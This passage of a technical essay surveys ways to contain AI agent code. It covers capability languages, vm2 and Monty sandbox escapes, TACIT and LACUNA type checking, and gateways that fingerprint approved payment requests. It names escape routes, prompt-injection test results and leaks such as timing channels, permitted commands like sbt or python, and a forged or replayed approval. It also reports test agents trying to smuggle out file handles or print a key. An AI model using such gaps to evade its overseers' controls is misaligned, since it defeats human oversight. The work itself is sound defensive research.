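This was rarely a problem for JavaScript's original users. Conffab's *Hardened JavaScript* explains that the browser's sandbox works well between two parties, the user and a stranger's program. The program can break things inside the sandbox without harming anyone else, because no other party's code runs there. A gateway that shares the sandbox with agent code is a third party, and the browser's design does not protect it from that code.

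Facebook ran into this problem when it let outside developers add applications to its pages. The applications ran in a restricted JavaScript called FBJS. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly found that FBJS let applications reach built-in functions that they all shared. Two applications could communicate by storing messages on one of these functions. Worse, a hostile application could break out of the sandbox by replacing a built-in that Facebook's own code used. They also found three holes in ADsafe, Yahoo's JavaScript subset for advertisements, including a version of the `toString` trick from the previous section.

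Google's Caja project tried to provide the whole object-capability model in the browser. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) argued in its specification that web applications, which usually strip scripts out of other people's content, could safely keep them if they were written in an object-capability language. Caja translated scripts into a safe subset of JavaScript called Cajita. It also had to tame the browser's document interface, which is large and keeps changing. The project is now archived, but a former member recalls in *Google Caja* that `Object.freeze`, JavaScript's standard function for making an object unchangeable, came directly from Miller's advocacy. The work continued under the name Hardened JavaScript.

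Hardened JavaScript makes two main changes. First, a function called `lockdown` repairs and freezes the built-ins, as Tessl's *Environment Hardening* describes, so nobody can replace `includes` afterwards. Second, untrusted code runs in a compartment, which has its own global scope. According to the package's page on npm, a new compartment has no ambient authority and none of the host's interfaces, such as `fetch` for network requests. The host chooses what to put in. The start-up code for the invoice agent would look roughly like this:

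```
lockdown();
const payments = harden({ request: handle });
const room = new Compartment({ payments, invoices: harden(invoiceTexts) });
room.evaluate(agentProgram);
```

The function `harden` freezes an object and everything reachable from it through its properties. Agoric's *Hardened JavaScript* gives the example of a function `makeCounter`, which keeps the variable `count` private in a closure and returns a hardened record with two methods, `incr` and `decr`. Anybody who holds the record can call both methods, but can't set `count` directly or replace `incr`. A host could also hand over `incr` alone, and the recipient could then only count upwards. Similarly, a host can give an agent `payments` at first and add a reference to the supplier records when a task requires it.

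The compartments all share the same built-ins, so programs in different compartments can recognise each other's arrays, as Socket notes. Sharing the built-ins is safe only because they are frozen and carry no authority.

Agoric runs smart contracts on Hardened JavaScript, and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses it to contain third-party code. Endo, the project that maintains Hardened JavaScript, also describes a companion tool, LavaMoat, which works out what access each third-party library appears to need and writes a policy that people can review. However, some older libraries stop working after `lockdown` because they modify the built-ins. A compartment also shares a thread with its host, so an endless loop in agent code would stop the gateway too. To avoid this, the agent could run in its own process and still hold `payments`, because Endo's message-passing system lets a program hold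 references to objects in other processes.

### The trouble with vm2

The Node.js library vm2 instead leaves the host's JavaScript unchanged and tries to keep untrusted code away from it. Whenever an object crosses between the host and the sandbox, vm2 wraps it in a proxy, much as a membrane does.

This barrier has failed repeatedly. In January, Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* (2026) reported a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let sandboxed code run arbitrary commands. In May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) listed another full escape, in which sandboxed code obtained the host's `process` object without help from the host program. A third critical escape, also rated 9.8, followed in August, according to OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026).

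The general fault behind the May escape, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert*, is that the proxies intercept only what JavaScript code does to an object. The JavaScript engine also moves objects around itself, for example when it handles errors. This bypasses the proxies, and it let an unwrapped error object from the host into the sandbox. Code there could follow references from that object to `process` and then run commands on the machine.

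So vm2's maintainers have to find every route by which the engine might pass an object across, including routes that a new engine version adds. Stefan and Mitchell found no fault in the membrane pattern when they model-checked it, but objects in their model could only send messages, and vm2 leaked by another route. The harm from a leak also depends on what the leaked object can reach. An unwrapped host object is disastrous in vm2 because the host's ordinary objects lead to so much authority. Hardened JavaScript removes the authority from the built-ins, so a stray reference to one of them gives an attacker much less.

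### Interpreters that start with nothing

Another way to meet the guarantees is to run agent code in an interpreter that has no operations for reaching the outside world. Monty, from the software company Pydantic, runs a subset of Python this way. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that with nothing configured, a program in Monty can't read a file, open a socket or start a process, because the interpreter doesn't implement those operations. The host can supply functions of its own. When the program calls one, Monty suspends the program, the host runs the function, and Monty resumes the program with the result. The invoice agent would need only a few lines:

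```
with Monty() as pool:
    with pool.checkout() as session:
        session.feed_run(agent_program,
            inputs={'invoices': invoice_texts},
            external_lookup={'request_payment': handle})
```

This is a request-only proxy at the interpreter level. Agent code can call `request_payment(...)`, but only the function's name and arguments leave the sandbox. The gateway's `handle` is still an ordinary Python function with a readable `__closure__`, but it is in the host's interpreter, where agent code can't access it.

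Pydantic says that this only stops agent code from using things the host didn't hand over. A host function runs with the host's full authority, so a developer who supplies `bank.transfer` in place of `handle` lets agent code transfer money without going through the gateway. Monty does help prevent one of the accidental leaks described earlier. A developer can expose a host object through a wrapper that permits only the methods the developer lists, which is none by default. If a permitted method returns another object, such as a receipt that leads to the bank connection, the call fails unless the developer has chosen a wrapper for that object too. Agent code gets a clock and a source of random numbers by default. Pydantic counts the clock as a weak capability, because a program can use it to measure time, and lets the host freeze it.

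The first guarantee was Monty's weak point. In 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could get a secret out of Monty, and *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) reports that someone did so in less than 48 hours. Monty is written in Rust, which normally prevents memory errors, but programmers can switch off some of the compiler's checks in blocks marked `unsafe`. One such block relied on the garbage collector, which sometimes freed objects that were still in use. The winner combined the two faults to run code outside the interpreter and read the secret. Attackers who can run their own machine code are no longer limited to the operations the interpreter provides.

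Pydantic fixed the fault and checked the other `unsafe` blocks. Hewitt counts it in Monty's favour that over a million requests exposed only one vulnerability of this kind, but the requests came from about 650 addresses, and one success in two days suggests that a determined attacker might find another. A sponsor that funded half the bounty for a second contest notes on Pydantic's site that if the host embeds Monty in its own process, a sandbox escape compromises the host. The Python package now runs Monty in a separate worker process with an empty environment, so an attacker who takes over a worker doesn't find the host's secrets in its memory. The attacker could still see later sessions, because a worker serves up to 1,000 of them by default, though the host can set that limit to one.

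WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that browsers and servers can run, offers the same arrangement for code from many languages. A module has its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions it imports, and the host decides what to supply for each import. The component model, a newer layer on top, adds a written description of each component's imports and exports, so a reviewer can see before a program runs that, for example, it imports only a function for requesting payments. Willison (2026) combined the two approaches in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* by compiling Monty to WebAssembly, which put one sandbox inside another. An attacker who corrupted Monty's memory would still have to break out of the WebAssembly module.

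Many WebAssembly runtimes also offer ready-made access to files and the network, usually as a direct capability instead of a request. Hex's *Security model*, the documentation of one small runtime, warns that its network grant only filters addresses. A module that can reach an address can send anything to it, including data from files the module can read. A grant for all addresses also includes the one from which cloud servers fetch their configuration and often credentials. In a request-only design, the host program should leave out such grants and supply only the gateway's function.

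### What mathematicians have proved

The argument in the previous section, that agent code can't obtain an executor unless somebody outside sends it one, relied on Miller's rules about how references spread. Maffeis and colleagues turned those rules into definitions that one can test against a language. Let auth(u) be an upper bound on everything that program u could read or write. Suppose another program, t, runs first, and write auth′(u) for the bound afterwards. If t changed nothing that u is able to read, then auth′(u) must equal auth(u). Otherwise,

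auth′(u) ⊆ auth(u) ∪ auth(t) ∪ new

where "new" covers whatever t created. In other words, u can gain at most what t already had, plus new objects. Maffeis and colleagues call a language with these properties authority-safe. They proved that every capability-safe language is authority-safe, and that a subset of JavaScript based on Caja's Cajita is capability-safe. They also proved that if no program's authority allows it to influence a later one, then none of them interferes with another.

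Their result covers programs that run one after another without influencing each other. An agent and its gateway have to communicate, and the reference graph is too crude for this case. Devriese and colleagues show this with an invented function, `deepInspect`, which returns every reference a value holds. A language with `deepInspect` could still obey the rules above, because they already count everything behind the proxy as within the agent's reach. But `deepInspect(payments.request)` would return `bank`, making the gateway useless. Python has a real feature, `__closure__`, that does much the same thing.

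Devriese and colleagues therefore proved a stronger property, which they call effect parametricity, for a small language that captures the core of JavaScript. A programmer first chooses which effects are acceptable. If every value that a piece of code starts with has only acceptable effects, then the code as a whole has only acceptable effects, whatever it does with those values. For the invoice agent, the programmer would prove that `handle` never calls `bank.transfer` unless `decide` has returned "allow". The theorem then covers every program the model could write.

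The theorem requires a definition of "acceptable" under which doing nothing is acceptable, and so is doing one acceptable thing after another. Suppose there is a daily limit of €10,000. If the definition covered each payment separately, two payments of €6,000 would both pass and together break the limit. The programmer therefore has to keep a running total in the gateway's private state and define acceptable payments in terms of that total. Devriese and colleagues similarly use a stored flag to handle a rule that allows only one output.

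Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) had a computer check their proofs in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*. They call a value "low" if it is safe to share with untrusted code, meaning that no code can use it to extract a direct reference to private state. They prove that a wrapper that lets others read a variable but not write to it is low if every value that can be read through it is low. A gateway that returns a receipt with a path to `bank` fails this condition, and one that returns a plain string meets it.

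Their main theorem, robust safety, applies to a program that exchanges only low values with the code around it. If an assertion in such a program has been verified, for instance that a payment has approval when it goes out, no surrounding code can make it fail. They proved the properties of several standard patterns, including membranes and the revocable forwarder, in a language with concurrent threads.

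These proofs are good evidence for the design, but they don't cover any particular deployment. The languages in them are much smaller than real JavaScript, and Swasey and colleagues say that such proofs are often tedious and need better automation before they scale to realistic languages. Robust safety also doesn't guarantee that the gateway keeps answering. The proofs all assume that the language behaves as defined, so they don't rule out faults in the machinery underneath it, such as Monty's memory fault and vm2's stray error object.

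### Objections to capability-safe languages

The blog post *Object capabilities overload references* (2013) accepts that capabilities give powerful guarantees but objects that they tend to be incompatible with reflection. This matters because debuggers, test tools and programs that save objects to disk often need to look inside objects they didn't create. A language designer can reduce the problem by making reflection itself a capability, so that it can be given to debuggers and withheld from agent code.

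Existing code is a bigger obstacle, because enormous libraries assume ambient authority and Joe-E's designers never meant to convert them. This matters less for an agent's own programs, which are mostly short and new, so the model can write them for whatever subset the host provides. Willison had the coding agent Claude Code examine Monty in May 2026, and it found that unsupported features generally produce clear, structured errors. A model can read such an error and try again, which is much easier than rewriting a library. Existing code remains an obstacle when an agent has to run somebody else's large codebase, as coding agents do every day.

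The hardest objection to answer is that language guarantees depend on the interpreter or engine having no serious bugs, and interpreters are complicated. A separate process or a container adds a second barrier, but a slower one. In Pydantic's published comparison for *Monty*, starting a fresh sandbox and running ten commands takes 1.2 milliseconds in Monty and 900 milliseconds in a local Docker container, partly because Monty uses workers that are already running. Those workers are separate processes, so a host can use both a language boundary and a process boundary, which makes sense for an agent that can move money.

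## Can a compiler reject unmediated effects before agent code runs?

Hardened JavaScript and Monty let a model-written program start and stop it only when it tries to use something it doesn't have. By then, its earlier lines may have requested half a batch of payments. A compiler can find the problem sooner because it checks the whole program before any of it runs. Joe-E's verifier partly does this. It rejects code outside the safe subset but doesn't record which capabilities each function can use.

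TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) does record this. Odersky, who designed the programming language Scala, and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL present it in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. An agent connected to TACIT writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools one at a time. It submits each program through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and the Scala compiler checks it. TACIT runs the program if it passes; otherwise the agent gets the error messages and can try again. The program can access files, processes and the network only through a small library.

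### Types that list capabilities

A type describes what kind of value an expression produces. A function of type `String -> Int`, for example, takes text and returns a whole number. An extension of Scala called capture checking adds a capture set to each type, which lists the capabilities that the value can use. Suppose `f` is an open file:

```
(s: String) => s.length      // type: String -> Int
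(s: String) => f.write(s)    // type: String ->{f} Unit
```

The second function writes to the file and returns `Unit`, Scala's type for no useful value. Its capture set is `{f}`. The first function has an empty capture set, so Scala leaves out the braces and calls the function pure. The compiler infers these sets from the code, so agent code can't hide a capability by not declaring it.

Capture sets also include references held through other objects. If a logger holds the file `out`, the logger's type is `Logger^{out}`, and the compiler won't treat a function that uses the logger as pure. The compiler is computing an upper bound on what each value can reach in the reference graph. Like Miller's bounds, it can be too large, because a function that mentions `f` only in a branch that never runs still has `f` in its set. The compiler accepts a value with a smaller set where a larger one is allowed,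 but not the reverse.

TACIT uses these sets to limit how long agent code can hold a capability. The library function `requestFileSystem` creates a capability `fs` for one folder, passes it to a block of code, and ends the access when the block returns. An agent might try to keep the access for longer:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/invoices") { fs =>
    () => fs.access("march.txt").read()
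}
later()
```

This block returns a function of type `() ->{fs} String`, which would read the file after the block ends. But `later` lives outside the block, where `fs` doesn't exist, so its type can't mention `fs` and the compiler rejects the program. Hiding `fs` in a list or an outside variable fails for the same reason. In one test run, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from such a block, and the compiler rejected the code because each handle's type included the file system it came from.

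Unlike a revocable forwarder, TACIT's block needs no switch to end the access. But an operator who notices something wrong while the block is running can't use the type system to stop it, so a system that moves money would still need an off switch.

### Secrets that agent code can process but not send

An agent may have good reasons both to read a confidential contract and to use the network. A sandbox that permits both actions can't stop the agent from reading the contract and then sending it to somebody. TACIT prevents this by wrapping the contents of files in designated folders in a type called `Classified`. Its most important method is `map`:

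```
trait Classified[T]:
    def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

Agent code passes a function to `map`, which runs it on the secret and returns the result wrapped. The plain arrow in `T -> U` means the function must be pure. It can count the words in a contract or extract a date, but it can't write to a file or contact a server, because those actions require a capability and a pure function holds none.

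For example, an agent in the tests tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`. TACIT's `println` requires an input/output capability, so the function's capture set wasn't empty and the compiler rejected it. Agent code can't get around this by opening a new file system inside `map`, because `requestFileSystem` requires the same capability.

If agent code prints a wrapped value outside `map`, the agent sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the real text. When a language model has to read the text, for example to summarise a contract, the library sends the wrapped text to a trusted local model and wraps the answer. The secret therefore never enters the context of the cloud model that runs the agent.

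### What safe mode forbids

Ordinary Scala lets programmers override the compiler when they know better. Untrusted code must not have that option, so TACIT compiles everything the agent writes in safe mode. Scala's *Safe Mode* documentation lists six restrictions:

- **No unchecked casts or pattern matches.** A cast makes the compiler treat a value as if it had a different type. Agent code could use one to relabel a function that writes to a file as pure, and then pass it to `map`.
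- **Nothing from the module `caps.unsafe`.** Its features let trusted programmers hide a capability from the checker.
- **No `@unchecked` annotations.** These switch off individual checks.
- **No reflection at run time.** Reflection can find and call methods by name after the compiler has finished its work.
- **Capture checking must be on, including for changes to variables.** Otherwise a function that seemed pure could copy a secret into an outside variable, and a later line could print it.
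- **Global objects only if their own code is safe.** Otherwise agent code could call an ordinary file library that doesn't ask for any capability.

The last rule requires somebody to decide which parts of the standard library are safe, with the same risk of mistakes as in Joe-E's list for Java. Scala's current list includes most of the core library but leaves out the global print functions.

Safe mode allows exceptions, although they can leak information. A function inside `map` could divide by zero whenever a key starts with the letter A, and anyone who saw the failure would learn that the key starts with A. Scala's designers considered it impractical to track every possible division by zero or out-of-memory error in the types. TACIT instead catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any other secret. The compiler also stops exceptions from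 carrying capabilities.

Catching everything can also cause bugs. The Scala forum post *Capture checking and lateral escape of Labels* gives an example in which `break(42)` should leave a surrounding block with the value 42, but a catch-all called `Try` intercepts it and the program continues with −1. The compiler accepts this because the capability to break never leaves its block. Nothing leaks in this example, but it shows that code can misuse a capability without letting it escape.

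The core type system behind the checker has machine-checked proofs. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds one, in the proof checker Lean 4, for an extension that lets types exclude whole kinds of capabilities. But Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode's guarantees still need to be proved. Scala's introduction to capture checking calls the feature "highly experimental and unstable".

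### Checking the program or checking each call

TACIT gives the agent an object that performs effects directly. When agent code calls `write` on a file handle, the library immediately writes to the file. A request-only proxy would instead pass the proposed text to a gateway, which could reject it.

TACIT leaves some checks until run time. The compiler can't determine which path a program will compute, so the library checks each path and throws an error if the path is outside the permitted folder. It also compares commands and network hosts with lists of permitted ones. If one deleted the library, agent code would lose all access to the outside world, so TACIT passes the deletion test for bypasses. But the library checks very little about each effect, and it lets agent code write any text to an allowed file.

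The compiler and the gateway have access to different information. Suppose an invoice agent prepares to pay €1,240 to an account number it read from an invoice. The compiler can verify that code that handles confidential contracts never accesses the bank, but it can't check the account number, which isn't available until the program runs. The gateway can check the account number but can't trace where the other fields came from. If the payment reference contained an encoded sentence from a contract, the gateway would probably miss it. Wrapping the contract in `Classified` would prevent agent code from putting the sentence there.

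A designer can use both by putting a request-only proxy in the library. Scala's documentation outlines one called `CheckedMailer`, which shows the user each e-mail and sends it only after the user agrees. Agent code can't call the real mailer, because it isn't marked as safe. The programmer marks `CheckedMailer` with `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the restrictions. The programmer should also ensure the compiler counts a call to `CheckedMailer` as an effect. Otherwise the compiler might treat a function that sends mail as pure, and agent code could call that function inside `map`.

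*ETAS* builds the combination into the language itself. An ETAS program issues typed requests, and the host decides whether to carry them out. Programmers can write rules about the order of requests, for instance that a request for human approval must come before any request to apply a patch to a code repository. Let A be the set of request sequences that the program might produce, as the compiler estimates it, and let P be the set of permitted sequences. The compiler accepts the program outright if

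Pref(A) ⊆ P

where Pref(A) contains every sequence in A and every unfinished beginning of one, since a program may stop halfway. If all the sequences in A break the rule, the compiler rejects the program. If only some do, it accepts the program but adds a monitor that checks each request at run time.

Even a program that passes outright needs more checking, because the human may refuse the approval it asks for. The program has to test the answer, and the host checks the actual arguments, including whether the human approved this particular patch.

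Rules about order can also miss harmful actions that they don't mention. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, imagine a rule under which an agent reads an e-mail and then replies. An agent that leaks a password between those two steps still obeys the rule. They suggest forbidding every action that a rule doesn't explicitly allow. ETAS does this, since a rule in ETAS also limits the program to the requests it names.

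### How TACIT did in tests

Odersky and colleagues built a safety test around a small software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys, a database and classified documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary user tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, giving 120 trials. Another 11 trials had a malicious user instead. In five of these the user asked outright for the secrets, and in six the user posed as somebody with authority, such as an administrator replacing passwords in an emergency. They ran all 131 trials on each model both with and without the `Classified` wrapper. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

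| Model | Secrets wrapped | Secure, 120 injection trials | Secure, 11 malicious requests | Secure, all 131 | Tasks completed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 100% | 81.8% | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | No | 97.5% | 27.3% | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Wrapping the secrets didn't make the agents less useful. Claude even completed more tasks with the wrapper, perhaps because without it the model sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection or ran out of time.

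The test measures exactly the property that the types are meant to guarantee, so a failure would have revealed a bug in the compiler, the library or the test. The 100% scores are good evidence that the implementation works on these programs, but they don't measure how often TACIT prevents harm in general, since an agent that deleted the whole project without printing a secret would have counted as secure. The models' own caution also contributed to the scores. Without any wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in only two trials and MiniMax in eleven, eight of them with malicious users.

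AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections against agents, gives a broader test. Odersky and colleagues moved its four domains (banking, office work, Slack and travel) to TACIT and ran two models through 1,926 injection trials. One attack counted as successful. The user had asked to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a second hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because the answer contained the second hotel's name. Odersky and colleagues argue that the types hadn't failed, because the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user. That seems right, although a user might still have acted on the planted advice.

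However, the agents in this version received a warning that side effects inside `map` happen immediately and an instruction to put them exactly where they wanted them. This suggests that the purity rule did not cover some of the benchmark's own tools, such as `sendMoney`. If so, much of the protection came from keeping injected text out of the main model's context.

The TACIT paper describes the system's task completion as comparable to that of CaMeL, a defence that tracks where data came from while a program runs. This overstates TACIT's performance in some cases. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

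Two further benchmarks tested whether writing typed Scala makes agents worse at ordinary work. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In both domains, three models each scored higher with Scala than with normal tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% through TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five problems. In the customer-service tests, compiler errors made agents retry only 0.3% to 7.9% of their programs, usually only once or twice.

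These results are strong evidence that models can write such an unusual language, but weaker evidence that they can handle capabilities. The published functions for the airline test, such as `cancelReservation(reservationId)`, don't take a capability as an argument, so the agents mostly had to get ordinary types right.

### A test that assumes the model obeys the attacker

A model that resists attacks on its own can make a weak defence look strong in tests like these. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran AgentDojo's Slack attacks on four recent models, and every model resisted all 105 attacks even with the security policies switched off. They therefore changed their system so that a sub-agent that read an injection received the attacker's text as its only instructions.

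The ELBA system uses Haskell, a language in which a function's type shows whether it can have side effects. A programmer gives each agent call an expected type, and the compiler rejects any program with effects that the type doesn't allow. If the expected type is a plain number, the agent can calculate but can't delete a file. For the Slack test, the expected type allowed only operations from a library that tracks where data came from. After a program reads a stranger's web page, the library blocks actions that the stranger shouldn't be able to influence.

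With these policies on, ELBA resisted all 735 injections for every model. Without them, it resisted 425–621. This is better evidence for the method than TACIT's perfect scores, because the models' caution could no longer help. But the policies also blocked legitimate actions, which reduced the number of tasks completed under attack from 494–558 to 294–351.

The compiler and the library stopped these attacks together. The compiler made sure that every effect went through the library, and the library blocked particular actions at run time. A request-only design divides the work in a similar way.

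### What the compiler leaves open

TACIT's guarantee doesn't cover other processes that a program starts. Any command the agent is allowed to run executes outside Scala, with whatever access the operating system gives it. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox for critical uses. It can be hard to tell which commands are safe. One of their examples is `sbt`, Scala's build tool, which runs code from the project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files can run almost anything. An example in the library's documentation allows `pip` and `python`, and a Python program can open files without going through TACIT.

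Timing is another gap. A pure function can't send a secret, but it can take longer to run when the secret starts with a certain letter, so someone who measures the delay learns a little each time. The guarantee excludes such channels.

The guarantee also depends on the code programmers mark with `@assumeSafe`. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache that stores a function's earlier results in a hidden variable. Safe mode would forbid changing that variable, so a programmer has to verify that it holds nothing except those results. The compiler accepts the annotation without checking that anyone did this. The trusted computing base therefore includes every such module, along with the compiler, the rest of the library, the system that runs the code and the local model.

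Finally, the types don't distinguish a good action from a bad one if both use the same capability. Code that writes wrong figures to the accounts folder will compile if the agent has permission to write there, and code that pays the wrong supplier will compile if the agent has `bank`.

This depends partly on how freely people grant permissions. According to Glama's *TACIT* page, which reproduces the project's description, a newer coding agent, ATC, denies access by default and lets the user grant it temporarily or for one session. The user is then again making access decisions while the agent works.

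### LACUNA and the gap in the program

In TACIT, the agent sends programs to a server. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, from the same EPFL group, put the agent inside an ordinary Scala program. A developer leaves a gap and states what type of value should fill it:

```
def agent[T](task: String): T
```

When the program reaches a call to `agent`, LACUNA sends the model the task, the expected type, the surrounding code and a list of the available variables. The model writes code to fill the gap, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had written it there. The code runs if it passes; otherwise the model gets the errors and tries again.

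The names in scope at the gap serve as the agent's permissions. If none of them refers to the network, the compiler rejects any code from the model that tries to name it. The model's code can contain further calls to `agent`, which the compiler checks in the same way. This would help with the kind of failure described earlier, in which a delegated agent skipped its parent's approval rule, if the only tool in scope was the one that asks for approval.

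LACUNA also avoids the half-finished batch of payments if the compiler can detect the fault. In one example, a variable `balance` holds 100. The model writes code that subtracts 50 and then returns text where the program expects a number. Python would have subtracted the 50 before reaching the mistake. LACUNA rejects all of the code, so `balance` is still 100. An error that appears only at run time, such as a dropped connection, can still leave the work half done.

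Scope limits the agent's authority only if developers also turn on capture checking and safe mode. Without safe mode, the model's code can use reflection or start an external process without holding any capability. Zhao and colleagues say developers should then treat that code as ordinary untrusted code.

All of the roughly 400 small compiler tests passed, but results on real tasks were mixed. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions, the best of three inexpensive models answered 27.1% correctly, and the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that model wrote. On τ²-bench, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. The ordinary tool-calling agent solved 90.0%, though the paper calls the two "on par". A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calls. In one domain, the compiler rejected 89% of the code Gemini wrote.

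TACIT did slightly better than tool calls on the same benchmark, so typed Scala alone probably doesn't explain why LACUNA did worse. But the two studies used different models and domains, and LACUNA's had only one trial per task.

In LACUNA's version of the AgentDojo test, 8 of 1,898 injections succeeded, compared with one for TACIT. LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight combinations of model and domain. Zhao and colleagues explain that the types can't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs.

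So the developer has to choose what is in scope with some care. An invoice program might contain this function:

```
def settle(invoice: String, payments: PaymentRequests^): String =
    agent[String]("Pay this invoice if it matches an order")
```

The model's code can read the invoice and submit a request through `payments`. It can also see definitions at the top level of the file. A developer who defines the executor, `bank`, there may therefore expose it to every agent call in the file, and code that calls `bank.transfer` directly could then compile.

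## What does the gateway examine before it lets a request through?

The pseudocode for the invoice gateway left two functions, `analyse` and `decide`, undefined. If agent code can only submit requests, these functions determine whether the money goes to the paper merchant or to a thief. They first identify the account and invoice that a request refers to. The gateway then locks the request so that nobody can change it, compares it with the agent's permissions and decides whether to approve it. If it approves the request, it makes the payment and records it.

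### From a name to the thing it names

A request consists of names, and the gateway's rules about them only work if it correctly identifies what they refer to. If the agent asks to pay a paper supplier, the gateway should take the account number from its own supplier records, because an attacker may have written the one on the invoice. If the agent asks to attach `invoices/../payroll.txt`, the gateway should check where the path leads, because it starts with the permitted folder but points to a file outside it.

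*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a permission system for coding agents that resolves such names by following every `..` and symbolic link (a file that points to another file) before it compares a path with the permitted folder. This doesn't catch every alias a file can have, so an alias can still be a way around the gateway. CapScope also splits a compound shell command into its parts and checks each one, so permission to run the test program `pytest` doesn't cover `pytest && curl ...`.

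*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives the agent references that mean nothing outside the system. For example, when a tool returns an invoice, the gateway stores it and gives the agent a short summary and a random reference, such as INV_42. The agent can plan with the summary and put INV_42 in a request, but only the trusted executor can exchange the reference for the invoice. Each reference works for one user and one session, expires after a set time, and allows delivery only to listed destinations.

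The references also keep confidential text away from the model, which a check on outgoing effects can't do. In a small test with 24 attacks, no secrets leaked through messages between agents when the references were in use. Without them, secrets leaked in five cases, even though the check on effects was still running.

### The gap between check and use

The gateway checks a request before carrying it out. If something changes in between, the gateway may execute an action it never approved. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The `toString` trick exploits this gap, which the invoice gateway closes by using a frozen copy.

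That works because the same function checks the request and makes the payment. When the policy and the executor are separate programs, something else must tie the approval to the exact request.

SecureClaw does this in two stages, called preview and commit. In the preview, the agent proposes a payment, and the gateway adds the fields that the agent mustn't choose, such as the user's identity and the session. It writes the complete request ρ in a fixed format, Canon(ρ), and computes

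h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ))

HMAC-SHA256 uses a secret key k to produce a short fingerprint, h, of the text. Any change to the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody without the key can compute a valid one. The policy engine's approval applies only to h.

During the commit, the executor recomputes h from the request it is about to carry out and compares it with the approved value. It also checks that the approval is genuine, recent and unused, and that the user has confirmed the action if the policy requires it. If any check fails, the executor does not make the payment.

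If somebody changes €1,240 to €12,400 after the preview, the fingerprints no longer match. Ma and Schmid tested this by raising a payment from $100 to $10,000, redirecting it, forging an approval and replaying an old one. The executor blocked all four attacks and made the legitimate payment. With the check switched off, all four attacks succeeded. In a longer series, the executor refused 25 manipulated requests and accepted four valid ones. These tests sent hostile requests straight to the executor, so the model's caution can't explain the result. However, they cover only attacks the designers thought of.

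A policy check took about 15 milliseconds, or 149 milliseconds in an optional version that splits the work between two evaluators for privacy. By comparison, a model call typically takes half a second to two seconds.

*Faramesh* ties the decision to the canonical form mentioned earlier. In its worked example, three versions of one e-mail request differ in field order, a trailing space and an empty extra field, but all reduce to the same text and therefore the same fingerprint. The approval covers this fingerprint, the policy's version number and a fingerprint of the system's state. If a colleague pays an invoice after the gateway approves a request to pay it, the state changes and the executor rejects the old approval. An approval tied only to the request wouldn't prevent the second payment.

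A canonical form can also treat different requests as the same. For example, removing a trailing space rarely matters in an e-mail but can change a password. *Faramesh* also uses the fingerprint to prevent duplicates, and in a test that repeated the same request a million times, nothing ran twice. This is useful if an agent repeats a request after receiving the answer "unknown". But two genuine monthly payments of €1,240 to the same merchant would have the same fingerprint, so the request should include the invoice number.

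The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61. The evidence on bypasses is less clear. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, but the paper also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by its definition means that about seven attempts in 10,000 led to an execution without a valid approval. The paper attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced during the test, but that doesn't explain why those requests ran.

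### Matching the request against grants

Next, the gateway checks whether the agent has permission for the action. In CapScope, a capability is a pair

Cap[e, φ]

where e is a type of effect and φ is a test on the arguments that returns true or false. The capability covers a tool call if the tool has effect type e and its arguments pass φ. CapScope itself uses the types read, write and execute. An invoice gateway could add a type for payments, with a φ that is true when the payee is a known supplier and the amount is at most €2,000. This would cover the merchant's €1,240 but not a payment to an unknown account.

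Bouras and colleagues use the word "capability" differently from Miller. In CapScope, the agent holds no references. It names what it is requesting, and the harness looks for a matching entry in a table it keeps for that agent. They describe CapScope as a reference monitor, not an object-capability system. A request-only proxy could use the same kind of table.

CapScope fills the table before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes the permissions the task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and freezes it as a ceiling. When an agent delegates work, the harness gives the sub-agent only permissions that fit under the ceiling. Injected text can influence which of these permissions a sub-agent receives, but it can't raise the ceiling.

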